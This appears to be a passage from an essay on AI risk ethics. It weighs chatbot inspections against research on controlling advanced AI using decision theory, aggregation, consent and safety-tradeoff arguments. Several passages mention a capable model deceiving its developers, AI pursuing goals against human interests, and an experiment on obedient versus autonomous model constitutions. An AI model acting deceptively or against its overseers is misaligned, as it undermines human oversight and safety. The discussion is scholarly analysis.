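Another response is to keep every probability but give extra weight to bad outcomes. The leading theory of this kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains it with a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. She is sure to see 49 new species at one, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the other. The gamble has the higher expected number, 50, and each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, yet it seems quite rational for her to take the certain 49.

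For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome and *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so the gamble on 100 birds is worth 25 and the birdwatcher goes where she will see 49. With more than two outcomes, the same function applies to each step up from the worst, using the probability of doing at least that well.

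In the running example, suppose that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving and that *r*(*p*) = *p*². If B raises the chance of survival by a small amount *c*, the gain is

((0.99 + *c*)² − 0.99²) × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.98 × *c* × 8,000,000,000

Measure A adds 10,000 lives whatever else happens. The two are equal when

*c* = 10,000 / (1.98 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0000006

or about 0.6 in a million, half the original figure. Aversion to risk therefore favours B, for the same reason that it makes people buy insurance. Extinction is the worst outcome, and B makes it less likely.

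The result depends on how likely survival is to begin with. If someone puts that chance at only 20 per cent, the same calculation raises the break-even reduction to about 3 in a million, because survival is then an unlikely good outcome and risk-averse people give such outcomes less weight.

Buchak's theory does not prevent fanaticism either. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still outweighs any certain benefit. Beckstead and Thomas show that this holds for every risk function the theory allows, unless value has an upper limit.

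### Wanting to make a difference

Many people would expect a cautious regulator to choose A, because A is sure to save lives and B will almost certainly save none. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, trace this thought to an aversion to the risk of making no difference oneself. One of their examples is a donor, Evie, who believes that work against extinction has the highest expected value but prefers to fund global health because her money will then very probably do some good. Aversion to risks for the world would not explain her preference, since extinction is the greatest of those risks.

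Applying the same weighting to the difference made, instead of to the final outcome, changes the arithmetic completely. A makes a difference of 10,000 lives for certain. B makes a difference of 8 billion lives with probability *c* and none otherwise. They are equal when

*c*² × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000

so that *c* is about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. That is roughly 900 times the original break-even reduction and almost 1,800 times the figure for aversion to bad outcomes. Hilary Greaves put the underlying point bluntly to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: people who want to be certain of making a difference should not work on preventing extinction.

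Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In one of their examples, the value of the world depends on a coin toss and on what a donor does. The table uses their figures, with one extra unit of value for the riskier option.

| Donor's choice | World's value if heads | World's value if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady project | 20 | 10 |
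| Risky project | 10 | 21 |

The world's final value is equally likely to be 10 or 20 with the steady project, and 10 or 21 with the risky one, so the risky project is plainly better. But the steady project always adds 10, while the risky one adds either nothing or 21. A donor who is averse enough to making no difference will therefore choose the steady project and leave the world with worse prospects.

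The same attitude can lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. If both donors choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them and do no harm. If both choose the safe project because each wants to be sure of making a difference, they still save four lives but do harm twice.

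*Better difference-making views* proposes changes that avoid some of these results, such as no longer treating inaction as the fixed baseline. Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference isn't pure benevolence, but they don't claim it is always wrong. A private donor may reasonably want to have visible achievements in their life. A regulator has a weaker excuse, because it spends public money on behalf of people who care whether they live, not whose programme saved them.

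### If the future could be terrible

The calculation that favoured B treated extinction as the worst possible outcome, but Pettigrew considers a model that includes a worse one. Humanity may have a billion years of extraordinary happiness, a billion years of unremitting misery, something in between, or extinction within a century. The happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million, and the misery is as bad as the happiness is good. A donation lowers the 1 per cent chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other futures in proportion. By expected value, the donation is an excellent use of money, worth about a billion years of very happy life.

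With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weights change dramatically:

happy future: (1/100,000)² = 1 in 10 billion

miserable future: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)² ≈ 2 in 10 million

The miserable future is a hundred times less likely but gets 2,000 times the weight. Preventing extinction then ranks below doing nothing, and hastening extinction ranks first. Pettigrew gets the same ranking for any *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k* with *k* above 1.5, which is fairly moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with this attitude would choose seeing 35 species for certain over a 50% chance of seeing 100.

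Pettigrew also argues that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the most risk-averse among them. For example, a climber leading a roped party up a dangerous slope should turn back if three of the eight are unwilling to risk serious injury, even if the other five would go on. If that is right, even a philanthropist who is comfortable with risk should be cautious when choosing for everyone else.

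Pettigrew doesn't recommend ending humanity. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermist's way of valuing futures is wrong, or that it is wrong to judge acts only by their consequences, and he takes no side. The ranking also depends on guesses that nobody can check. If the miserable future were a hundred times less likely than he supposes, the same formula with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would again favour preventing extinction.

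*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that strong risk aversion might be a reason to reduce future dangers directly rather than escape them by dying out. This seems the best answer for AI. Research on controlling advanced systems could reduce the risk of a permanent AI dictatorship as well as the risk of extinction, making a miserable future less likely. A measure that only kept people alive, whatever their lives were like, would be more vulnerable to Pettigrew's argument. A regulator who counts only people alive today would give no weight to even a billion years of misery for later generations.

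### Choosing without probabilities

Expected value and Buchak's formula both require a probability. If the regulator thinks no figure for B deserves trust, it needs a rule that works without one, such as maximin or minimax regret. Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax regret instead compares options by their regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have been. The regulator then chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

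In the table, the 10,000 patients die unless the regulator funds A. Regret is the number of extra deaths compared with the better choice.

| Situation | Deaths with A | Deaths with B | Regret with A | Regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe is coming | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| A catastrophe is coming and B would prevent it | 8 billion | 10,000 | 7,999,990,000 | 0 |
| A catastrophe is coming and B would not prevent it | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |

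Maximin gives a tie, because everyone may die under either option. But if the regulator compares the lives each measure saves, the worst result is 10,000 for A and none for B, so maximin favours A. As with risk aversion, the verdict depends on whether the regulator evaluates the state of the world or its own contribution.

Minimax regret favours B, since the largest possible regret is 10,000 deaths with B and almost 8 billion with A. It would still favour B even if B's chance of success were one in a trillion, because the rule ignores probability. Minimax regret therefore shares the main fault of fanaticism, because anyone following it would give the inspectors' budget to any scheme that might conceivably save the world.

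Adding another measure to the list can also change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes measure C, which might prevent a different catastrophe that B can't prevent. If the regulator then chooses B, its maximum regret over not choosing C is again 7,999,990,000 deaths. A, B and C now all have the same maximum regret, so the rule no longer favours B over A.

Complete ignorance is rare. The regulator may not know whether B's effect is 0.5 or 50 in a million, but it can be confident that serious research on control has a better chance of success than a crank's scheme. A rule that ignores this knowledge is hard to defend as the only guide, though a table of regrets still helps show what each choice puts at stake.

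### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle. Under its weaker form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a sound answer to anyone who demands proof of an AI catastrophe before spending anything on B. But it doesn't help us choose between A and B, because both protect people from serious harm.

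The stronger form forbids any activity that might cause a disaster until the activity's supporters have shown that it is safe. Applied to advanced AI, this seems to require a halt. But halting might also be disastrous, either because a long delay could lead to deaths, as Bostrom thinks, or because a secret project with fewer safeguards takes over. A principle that forbids anything that might cause a disaster would then forbid both launching and halting, so it would give no guidance.

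Supporters of precaution can reply that the principle should apply only to dangers that are plausible enough, and that extinction deserves more precaution than slower medical progress. Price accepts that any practical version of such a principle has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. These changes are sensible, but they bring precaution much closer to the approach it was meant to replace, because someone now has to judge how plausible each disaster is and how bad it would be.

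### Cluelessness about the long run

People who apply the precautionary principle assume they know whether a measure helps or harms. Some philosophers doubt that anyone knows this about a measure's effects on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill discuss several forms of this worry, which philosophers call cluelessness.

The mildest form concerns accidental side effects. Saving a patient, or even going shopping, changes who meets whom and therefore which people are born, and centuries later one of them might be a tyrant or a great scientist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that nobody has reason to expect more tyrants than scientists from one choice than another, so these effects cancel out in an expected value. They see AI safety research differently because it has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to consider such research no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

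More troublingly, people may be unaware of the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages. Supporting science might have been the best thing they could do for later generations, but they would probably have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. People today may be making an equally large mistake. Greaves and MacAskill reply that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what people know at the time, and that the calculation can include the possibilities nobody has thought of as one more case. This defends the medieval longtermists against a charge of irrationality, but any forced conversions would still have harmed people.

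Another objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill calculate what it would take to defeat their own case. Suppose that only 10^14 people are still to come, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion would remove 0.001 per cent of that danger. Then $100 saves

10^14 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 / 10,000,000 = 0.001 lives

compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. They consider this combination of guesses unreasonable, while granting that others disagree.

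When the evidence is this poor, perhaps the regulator should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. B is then better than A only if it is better on every probability in the range. The earlier estimates of how much B cuts the risk, based on the two groups of forecasters, ran from 0.6 to 100 in a million. The break-even point of 1.25 in a million lies inside that range, so neither measure is better than the other, and the regulator may choose either. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to defeat longtermism, but their argument depends on the enormous number of future lives, so it doesn't help a regulator who counts only people alive now.

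People also tend to dislike unknown odds as such. Most would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they are betting on. This attitude, called ambiguity aversion, seems to favour A, whose effects are much better understood.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with a variation on the bet. Suppose someone already stands to win $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn, and can now add a bet on black. Betting on black from the same urn guarantees exactly one win, which removes all the uncertainty. Similarly, the chance of extinction is already very uncertain, and a measure that reduces it may make the world's prospects less uncertain, even if nobody knows how much the measure achieves. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though other philosophers defend it.

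### Keeping options open

When people expect to learn more, they have a reason to avoid choices that they can't undo. Economists call the benefit of waiting in such cases option value, and a simple example shows where it comes from. Suppose a developer has an AI system that would save 200 million lives if it is safe and kill all 8 billion people if it isn't, and that the chance of its being unsafe is 1 per cent. If the only alternative is never to launch it, the expected gain from launching is

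0.99 × 200 million − 0.01 × 8 billion = 118 million lives

so expected value favours a launch. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the system is safe, but that 10 million of those 200 million people would die in the meantime. The developer would launch only a safe system, and the expected gain from waiting is

0.99 × 190 million ≈ 188 million lives

which is 70 million more. The gain comes entirely from being able to cancel the launch. No aversion to risk is involved, and the probabilities are the same as before.

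If the tests reveal nothing, the developer faces the same gamble a year later with 10 million fewer people to save. Catching every unsafe system would save 80 million lives in expectation, and the delay would lose about 10 million, so waiting is worthwhile if the tests would catch at least one unsafe system in eight without rejecting safe ones. Bostrom's model of safety testing depends on the same logic. A pause has no option value if nobody runs tests or the developer would ignore the results.

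Both choices in this example are partly irreversible, since the people who die during the delay cannot be brought back. But extinction also leaves no one to make later choices. After a needless delay, the survivors can still launch the system, change the tests or decide to move faster next time.

Option value can also be a reason to postpone spending on B. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could put money into a fund for the far future and spend it when a good enough opportunity appears. Risky investments such as shares and housing returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Even a 90 per cent chance that some government misuses the fund within a century is only about a 2 per cent chance each year, so they expect the fund's growth to more than offset the risk of losing it.

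That plan makes sense only if the opportunity comes before the catastrophe. If advanced AI is three years away, the money would still be unspent when it arrived. Some of the knowledge the regulator is waiting for may also come only from the research. In that case, a version of B just large enough to show whether the approach works would be worth funding, even if its own chance of preventing a catastrophe were below break-even.

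## Do people harmed today have claims that larger numbers cannot outweigh?

The rules for choosing under uncertainty can all treat the 10,000 patients whom measure A saves as a quantity to weigh against another. Many critics of longtermism reject this. They would say that a company selling a chatbot that gives deadly advice wrongs the people who follow the advice, and that somebody ought to stop the company and repair the damage. They would add that a larger benefit to other people doesn't cancel the wrong, just as saving two patients doesn't excuse a surgeon who kills a third through carelessness.

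Four separate arguments can support this view. People have rights against being harmed, justice requires attention to the groups that suffer most, those who cause harm owe something to their victims, and many small claims may not add up to one large one. These arguments don't support measure A equally.

### Rights, injustice and responsibility

Loi and colleagues argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and that people's moral worth cannot be added up until a large enough population outweighs every present duty. They accuse longtermists of "false precision" for basing calculations on experts' personal judgements. They also describe an "illusion of neutrality", in which a calculation about extinction looks impartial because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but gives dignity and justice little weight merely because they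 are hard to quantify.

A regulator can avoid false precision by treating a forecast as a rough guide, but the point about neutrality is harder to answer. The break-even reduction counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a wrongful arrest caused by face-recognition software.

Rights have most force against the people who violate them. A company can't justify offering a chatbot it knows to be deadly by giving the profits to research on controlling advanced AI, even if the research would save more lives in expectation. The regulator is in a different position because it is deciding whom to protect from harm that others cause. People also have a right to protection from an AI catastrophe, and developers who killed everyone through recklessness would violate the right to life of 8 billion people. A regulator that cares only about rights therefore still has to choose between A and B.

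The argument from justice is about who bears the harm. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" Software that screens job applicants or manages social services can harm women, racial minorities and poor people even when it works as its designers intended, and talk of risks to "humanity" hides this.

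Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the drive to build AGI to a family of ideologies, including longtermism, that they say has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They think the language of safety helps companies escape accountability while their products harm marginalised groups. This history may explain why some people find longtermism attractive, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the long-term danger from AI is real.

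One reply to the argument from justice is that extinction would kill the same vulnerable people. Suppose that everyone whom A saves belongs to a disadvantaged group, and that the regulator counts each such life three times. If half the world's people belong to groups like these, the break-even reduction becomes

(3 × 10,000) / (3 × 4,000,000,000 + 4,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0000019

or 1.9 in a million, which is only half as high again as the original figure. This answers anyone who thinks that catastrophe is a worry for the privileged. It doesn't answer the complaint that some people are paying for other people's convenience. If the dangerous chatbots mostly serve patients who can't afford a doctor, that is a reason to fund A which no death toll captures.

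Who is responsible for a harm also matters. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observe that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. They argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit either present or potential dangers. A factory owner who pays for asteroid defence still owes the neighbours clean water, and a chatbot company owes its own customers something that a charity doesn't. But a company that builds advanced AI also creates the risk of catastrophe, so it has special duties concerning both present harm and catastrophe. Governments could make such companies pay for A's inspectors, so that A would no longer compete with B for public money.

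### Do small claims add up?

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a man lying unconscious on a railway line and a bystander who can save him only by stopping a train, which would make all its passengers late. With enough passengers, the inconvenience would add up to more harm than one death, yet it seems clear that the bystander must stop the train however many people are on it. Someone could accept this and still think that the larger number should win when lives are at stake on both sides.

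One explanation is that no single person suffers the total harm, since each passenger is only a little late. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, defends a radical version of this view, which goes back to the philosopher John Taurek. Suppose a supply of medicine can save either five people or David, who needs all of it. Saving the five is better for them and worse for David, but Taurek thought there was nobody for whom it is better that five people live instead of one. Some philosophers conclude that the fair response is to give David and the five an equal chance of being saved.

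That is hard to accept when the choice is between one death and a million. A more moderate view lets claims add up when they are similar in strength, so ten people's claims to avoid paralysis can outweigh one person's claim to avoid death, but no number of claims to avoid a headache can.

*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen, 2022) argues that both versions conflict with strong longtermism. In one example, Lisa can either pay for one life-saving treatment now or endow a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Ensuring humanity's survival may be like endowing the foundation. Even if coming into existence is a benefit, Heikkinen thinks it is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty, so the claims of possible future people, however many there are, might never outweigh those of the very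 poor.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. For example, it is permissible to lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen answers that being saved from death is a much stronger claim than not being lied to, so the example doesn't show that many tiny claims can override a large one. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help much against measure B, because for the 8 billion people alive today the harm in an AI catastrophe is death, as it is for A's patients. The measures differ in how much they change each person's chance of dying.

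### Named patients and unknown ones

Contractualism is the moral theory most often used to handle such differences. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, as Suikkanen explains it, an action is right if it can be justified to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time, so a billion weak objections are no stronger than one weak objection.

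Suppose measure B cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It then saves 80,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as A. Suppose also that the 10,000 people whom A would save are already ill and that the regulator has their names. Each of them can object that they will almost certainly die if the regulator chooses B. The strongest objection anyone has to A is that choosing it lowers their chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, so the regulator must choose A.

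Suppose instead that nobody knows who the 10,000 are and that everyone alive is equally likely to be among them. Measure A improves each person's chance of survival by 1.25 in a million, which is the original break-even reduction, while B improves it by 10 in a million. Everyone has a stronger objection to A than to B, so the regulator should choose B. Adding up expected lives also favors B. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes this agreement as one side of a dilemma. If contractualists judge policies by expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. If they judge by actual outcomes, they struggle to justify most public policy, because almost any policy will turn out badly for somebody.

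Real chatbot inspections fall between the two cases. The inspectors can't name the patients they would save, but inspections don't protect people who never ask a chatbot about their health. If 100 million people use the chatbots, A gives each user 1 chance in 10,000 of being saved, ten times what B gives. A strict comparison of individual claims therefore favors A, and would do so until the users numbered a billion. But these two claims are much closer in strength than a claim to be saved from death and a claim to be spared a headache. Anyone who lets similar claims add up could reasonably count both, and would then choose B. The case for the inspectors is therefore weaker than the case for a hospital with 10,000 dying patients.

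These comparisons are *ex ante*, meaning they are based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An *ex post* comparison is based on the harm to whoever turns out to suffer it. The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach with an example, given here in Heikkinen's simplified version. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. One vaccine fails at random, so 10,000 unknown children will still die. The other always works but kills the 10,000 children who carry a certain gene, and doctors know who they are. Ex post, the vaccines are equally bad because 10,000 children die either way. Frick would use the first because it exposes every child to a 1 per cent risk of death, whereas the second is certain to kill particular children.

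Curran argues that the ex post approach is no more favourable to B, even though any lives that B saved would be as real as A's. In Curran's main example, a philanthropist can treat ten dying patients or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of AI killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but in every outcome either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. The philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that 50 others would otherwise have died, because almost certainly none would have. If AI killed people independently, as traffic accidents mostly do, the research would save about 50 people, and the ex post view could favour it.

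The table applies these approaches to the running example, with B cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

| Method of comparison | The regulator knows A's patients | Anyone might be one of A's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected lives | B | B |
| Compare each person's prospects (ex ante) | A | B |
| Compare those who turn out to be harmed (ex post) | A | A |

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* offers a reason for giving A priority. Only actual people can demand a justification, so a claim that certainly belongs to someone should come before one that may not. A's patients certainly exist, even if we can't name them, while there may never be any victims of an AI catastrophe.

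The bottom right entry of the table is still hard to defend. If anyone could be one of A's patients, all 8 billion people are more likely to survive under B, so respect for individuals is a poor reason to choose A. Curran grants that ex post views conflict with the very plausible principle that we should choose the option that gives everyone better prospects. Moreno adds that people who don't yet know which group they will be in could all agree to save the larger one, because that policy improves everyone's chances. Such an agreement can't include future generations, because people alive today already know that they would lose from it.

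### Where one-by-one comparison stops working

Curran also rejects the moderate view's argument for B when the patients are known. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry ought to cross despite a tiny risk of being killed, so his claim to avoid that risk can't compete with the child's claim to live. Curran infers that the tiny risks of 100 million people can't compete with ten near-certain deaths either.

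This is convincing for a single rescue but less so for a policy. Suppose a government faces this choice 1,000 times and always chooses known patients over a programme like B. Each choice looks respectful, and together they save 10 million people. But if the effects of the rejected programmes would have added up, the choices also expose everyone to a serious danger, an extra 1 per cent chance of dying, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

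Frick doesn't give known victims absolute priority. As Heikkinen reports, that would mean sacrificing any number of unknown people to save one known person, so Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right. Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), which gives an earlier version of the argument, suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently support saving the man on the railway line and also permit work against catastrophes and natural disasters.

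Curran stresses that claims to protection are weak mainly because a typical programme changes the risk so little, even if the risk itself is high. But a treaty that cut the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent would give every living person an extra 1 chance in 10 of survival, a thousand times what A gives each chatbot user. The argument can therefore favour A over one more research programme without counting against international action on a much larger scale. In Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, Heikkinen very tentatively suggests that even strong longtermism might survive these objections as a guide for institutions, though not for individuals.

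### Consent to a gamble with everyone's life

People may also object to a risk because nobody asked them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks that AI companies are taking a similar gamble with 8 billion lives, and that, unlike the driver, they have asked almost nobody. Advanced AI could bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved, which is a reason to ask people to accept the risk but does not justify imposing it without asking.

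In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström accepts that giving each of 8 billion people a similar veto over new technologies would have halted most of the progress that made the world rich. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This standard is weaker because a minority could be outvoted and would still die with everyone else if the gamble failed. The justification is that a fair vote is the best available way to settle a question on which people can't each choose separately.

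Voters would also need to know how many gambles they were approving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct, so consent to one release can't count as consent to the next 34.

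Safety measures also burden people who haven't agreed to them. Taxpayers fund B, patients may die because the regulator didn't fund A, and a long pause could delay cures. Giving everyone a veto would rule out both a delay and a launch, much as the strong precautionary principle seems to. Anyone who appeals to consent therefore has to explain why one needs wider agreement than the other.

Part of the explanation is that a launch exposes people to a new danger, while a pause withholds a benefit they don't yet have. Most people judge a driver who runs over a stranger more harshly than one who refuses to take a stranger to hospital. The two decisions also affect different people. A parliament can agree to spend its own taxpayers' money on B, and voters can later replace it with one that won't, but it can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the rest of the world, and no later vote could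 reverse an extinction.

These differences matter less when a safety measure takes away something people already rely on. If a government shut down a medical AI that was keeping patients alive, in order to reduce an uncertain future risk, it would itself endanger those patients. They would have a strong claim to be heard before the decision and to receive other care after it.

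## What if a measure lowers one kind of risk and raises the other?

The running example has mostly assumed that neither measure makes the other risk worse, but real measures can. Suppose the chatbot inspections work so well that people come to trust AI, investors put more money into it, and a dangerous system arrives sooner. If the inspections raise the chance of extinction by 1.25 in a million, they cause 10,000 deaths in expectation, as many as they prevent. The break-even figure is therefore also the largest harmful side effect that A can have before it does more harm than good. Nobody could measure a side effect that small, so the regulator has to think about how one might arise.

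### A climber who is bound to fall

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that some safety measures make a catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

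Their argument about AI has four premises:

- a safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result;
- with safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them;
- nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

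If all four are true, people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and they find the conclusion surprisingly hard to avoid. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments and locking a front door, because these don't make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time. Taking a bad medical chatbot off the market seems exempt too, unless it makes people trust AI more and so speeds up AI development.

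Suppose that an early failure costs 1 unit of harm and a late one costs 100. Without the safety measure, the early failure is certain. With it, the early failure doesn't happen, and there is a chance *p* that no failure ever does. The measure is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × 100 < 1

so *p* must be more than 0.99. Even a measure with a 90 per cent chance of preventing failure for ever would be a mistake, since its expected cost is 10 units instead of 1. If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the late one kills 8 billion, the remaining risk has to be below 1.25 in a million.

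However, this calculation assumes that the early failure prevents the late one. A climber with a broken leg goes home, but an industry that has caused a disaster may carry on. Let *q* be the chance that the late failure follows the early one anyway. The measure is then worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × 100 < 1 + 100*q*

so *p* only has to be more than 0.99 − *q*. If *q* is one half, a 50 per cent chance of lasting success is enough. If the late failure is certain to follow, the measure is worth having even if all it does is prevent the early one. The argument therefore depends heavily on how governments and companies would react to a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

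Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar reply. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Their answer is that AI is less predictable. The destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security, and an AI industry that looks safe might attract more money and reach the final disaster sooner. Both are possible, but the industry might also learn nothing from an early disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence about which is more likely.

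### Can safety keep up?

The most direct reply is to deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues say that making disasters rarer only postpones the next one until AI is more powerful, so safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They see three obstacles to this. All safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers and power switches. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while destruction only requires power. And even if AI's ability to protect people matched its ability to harm them on average, the ability to harm would sometimes be greater, and a late lapse would do more damage than an early one.

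These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make failure certain. The total risk can stay low if the yearly risk falls fast enough, and the same reply applies to Yampolskiy's claim that every security system eventually fails. But the argument doesn't require certain failure. In the example with harms of 1 and 100, a 5 per cent chance of late failure is already worse than an early failure that would have prevented it.

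Another reply is to limit the damage when safety fails. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures that do this, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. They doubt that such measures would help much in a final catastrophe, because nothing can bring back the dead, and they add that limiting the damage may also postpone failure. But they concede that, in the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell, even though they would also help her get higher. Vaccines and protective equipment are an even better case, because they would limit the deaths in a pandemic without helping anyone build a more powerful AI.

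A third reply is that a more serious failure teaches people more. A climber who breaks her ankle will take the danger more seriously than one who is only bruised. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This overlooks that what she learns on one climb may change how she attempts the next. But small failures also teach lessons, with much less harm, so the reply doesn't clearly favour preventing small failures. A regulator can avoid the problem by making inspectors publish what they find. For example, inspectors might report that a chatbot would have killed hundreds of patients, which would warn people before anyone died.

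A bystander could persuade the climber to come down instead of offering chalk. For AI, Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research, limits on hardware and a move away from certain kinds of safety work. Measure B is harder to classify. It aims to prevent the late failure, but it would work like chalk if it gave developers the confidence to build systems they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. The argument is strongest against a measure that makes today's product reliable enough to sell but does nothing to make its more powerful successors safe.

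### Harm from failing and harm from succeeding

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe a more specific conflict between safety aims. They distinguish harms of incompetence, which happen because an AI system is bad at its task, from harms of misdirected competence, which happen because it is good at something harmful. A chatbot that invents a drug dose causes the first kind, while a very capable system that pursues goals contrary to human interests would cause the second. The obvious way to reduce incompetence is to make the system more capable, but people worried about misdirected competence fear that increase in capability.

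Their main example is "hallucination", the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts. Reducing it would protect patients from bad advice. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better, which could help it deceive its developers if its goals were bad. Reducing flattery raises a similar problem. To challenge a user's pseudoscientific theory, a model may need better access to the facts and more willingness to contradict people. Jha and colleagues point out that someone who fears the concentration of power may not want companies to be able to override their users' beliefs.

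The same conflict can arise between two present harms. Researchers found that several face-recognition programs were racially biased, including one from IBM, which had tested such software within the New York police. Training the programs on more varied photographs would reduce false matches and so, presumably, wrongful arrests. It would also help the police watch the people whom the software used to misidentify. Whether someone should welcome the change therefore depends on whether they object to the errors or to the surveillance.

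Jha and colleagues argue from concepts and examples and ran no experiments. They leave to later research how often reducing hallucinations also increases the abilities needed for deception. The comparison between benefit and danger stays the same even if, as a regulator might argue, companies would make their chatbots more accurate anyway because customers want accuracy. In that case, the regulator's share of the benefit and its share of the danger shrink equally. It is more useful to look for a remedy that adds little general ability. Withdrawing a chatbot that gives deadly advice protects patients without making any model more capable, whereas a programme to make all models more knowledgeable might protect patients but also make the models more capable.

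### An experiment with obedience

Researchers can test some conflicts between safety aims. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) asked whether training a model to defer to people makes it easier to misuse. They trained language models to follow one of three "constitutions", or written lists of principles. The generic one required the model to be helpful and harmless. The virtuous one, based on Aristotle's ethics, encouraged autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence, guided by honesty and justice. The subordinate one drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" and emphasised obedience, care for humanity and acceptance of an assigned function.

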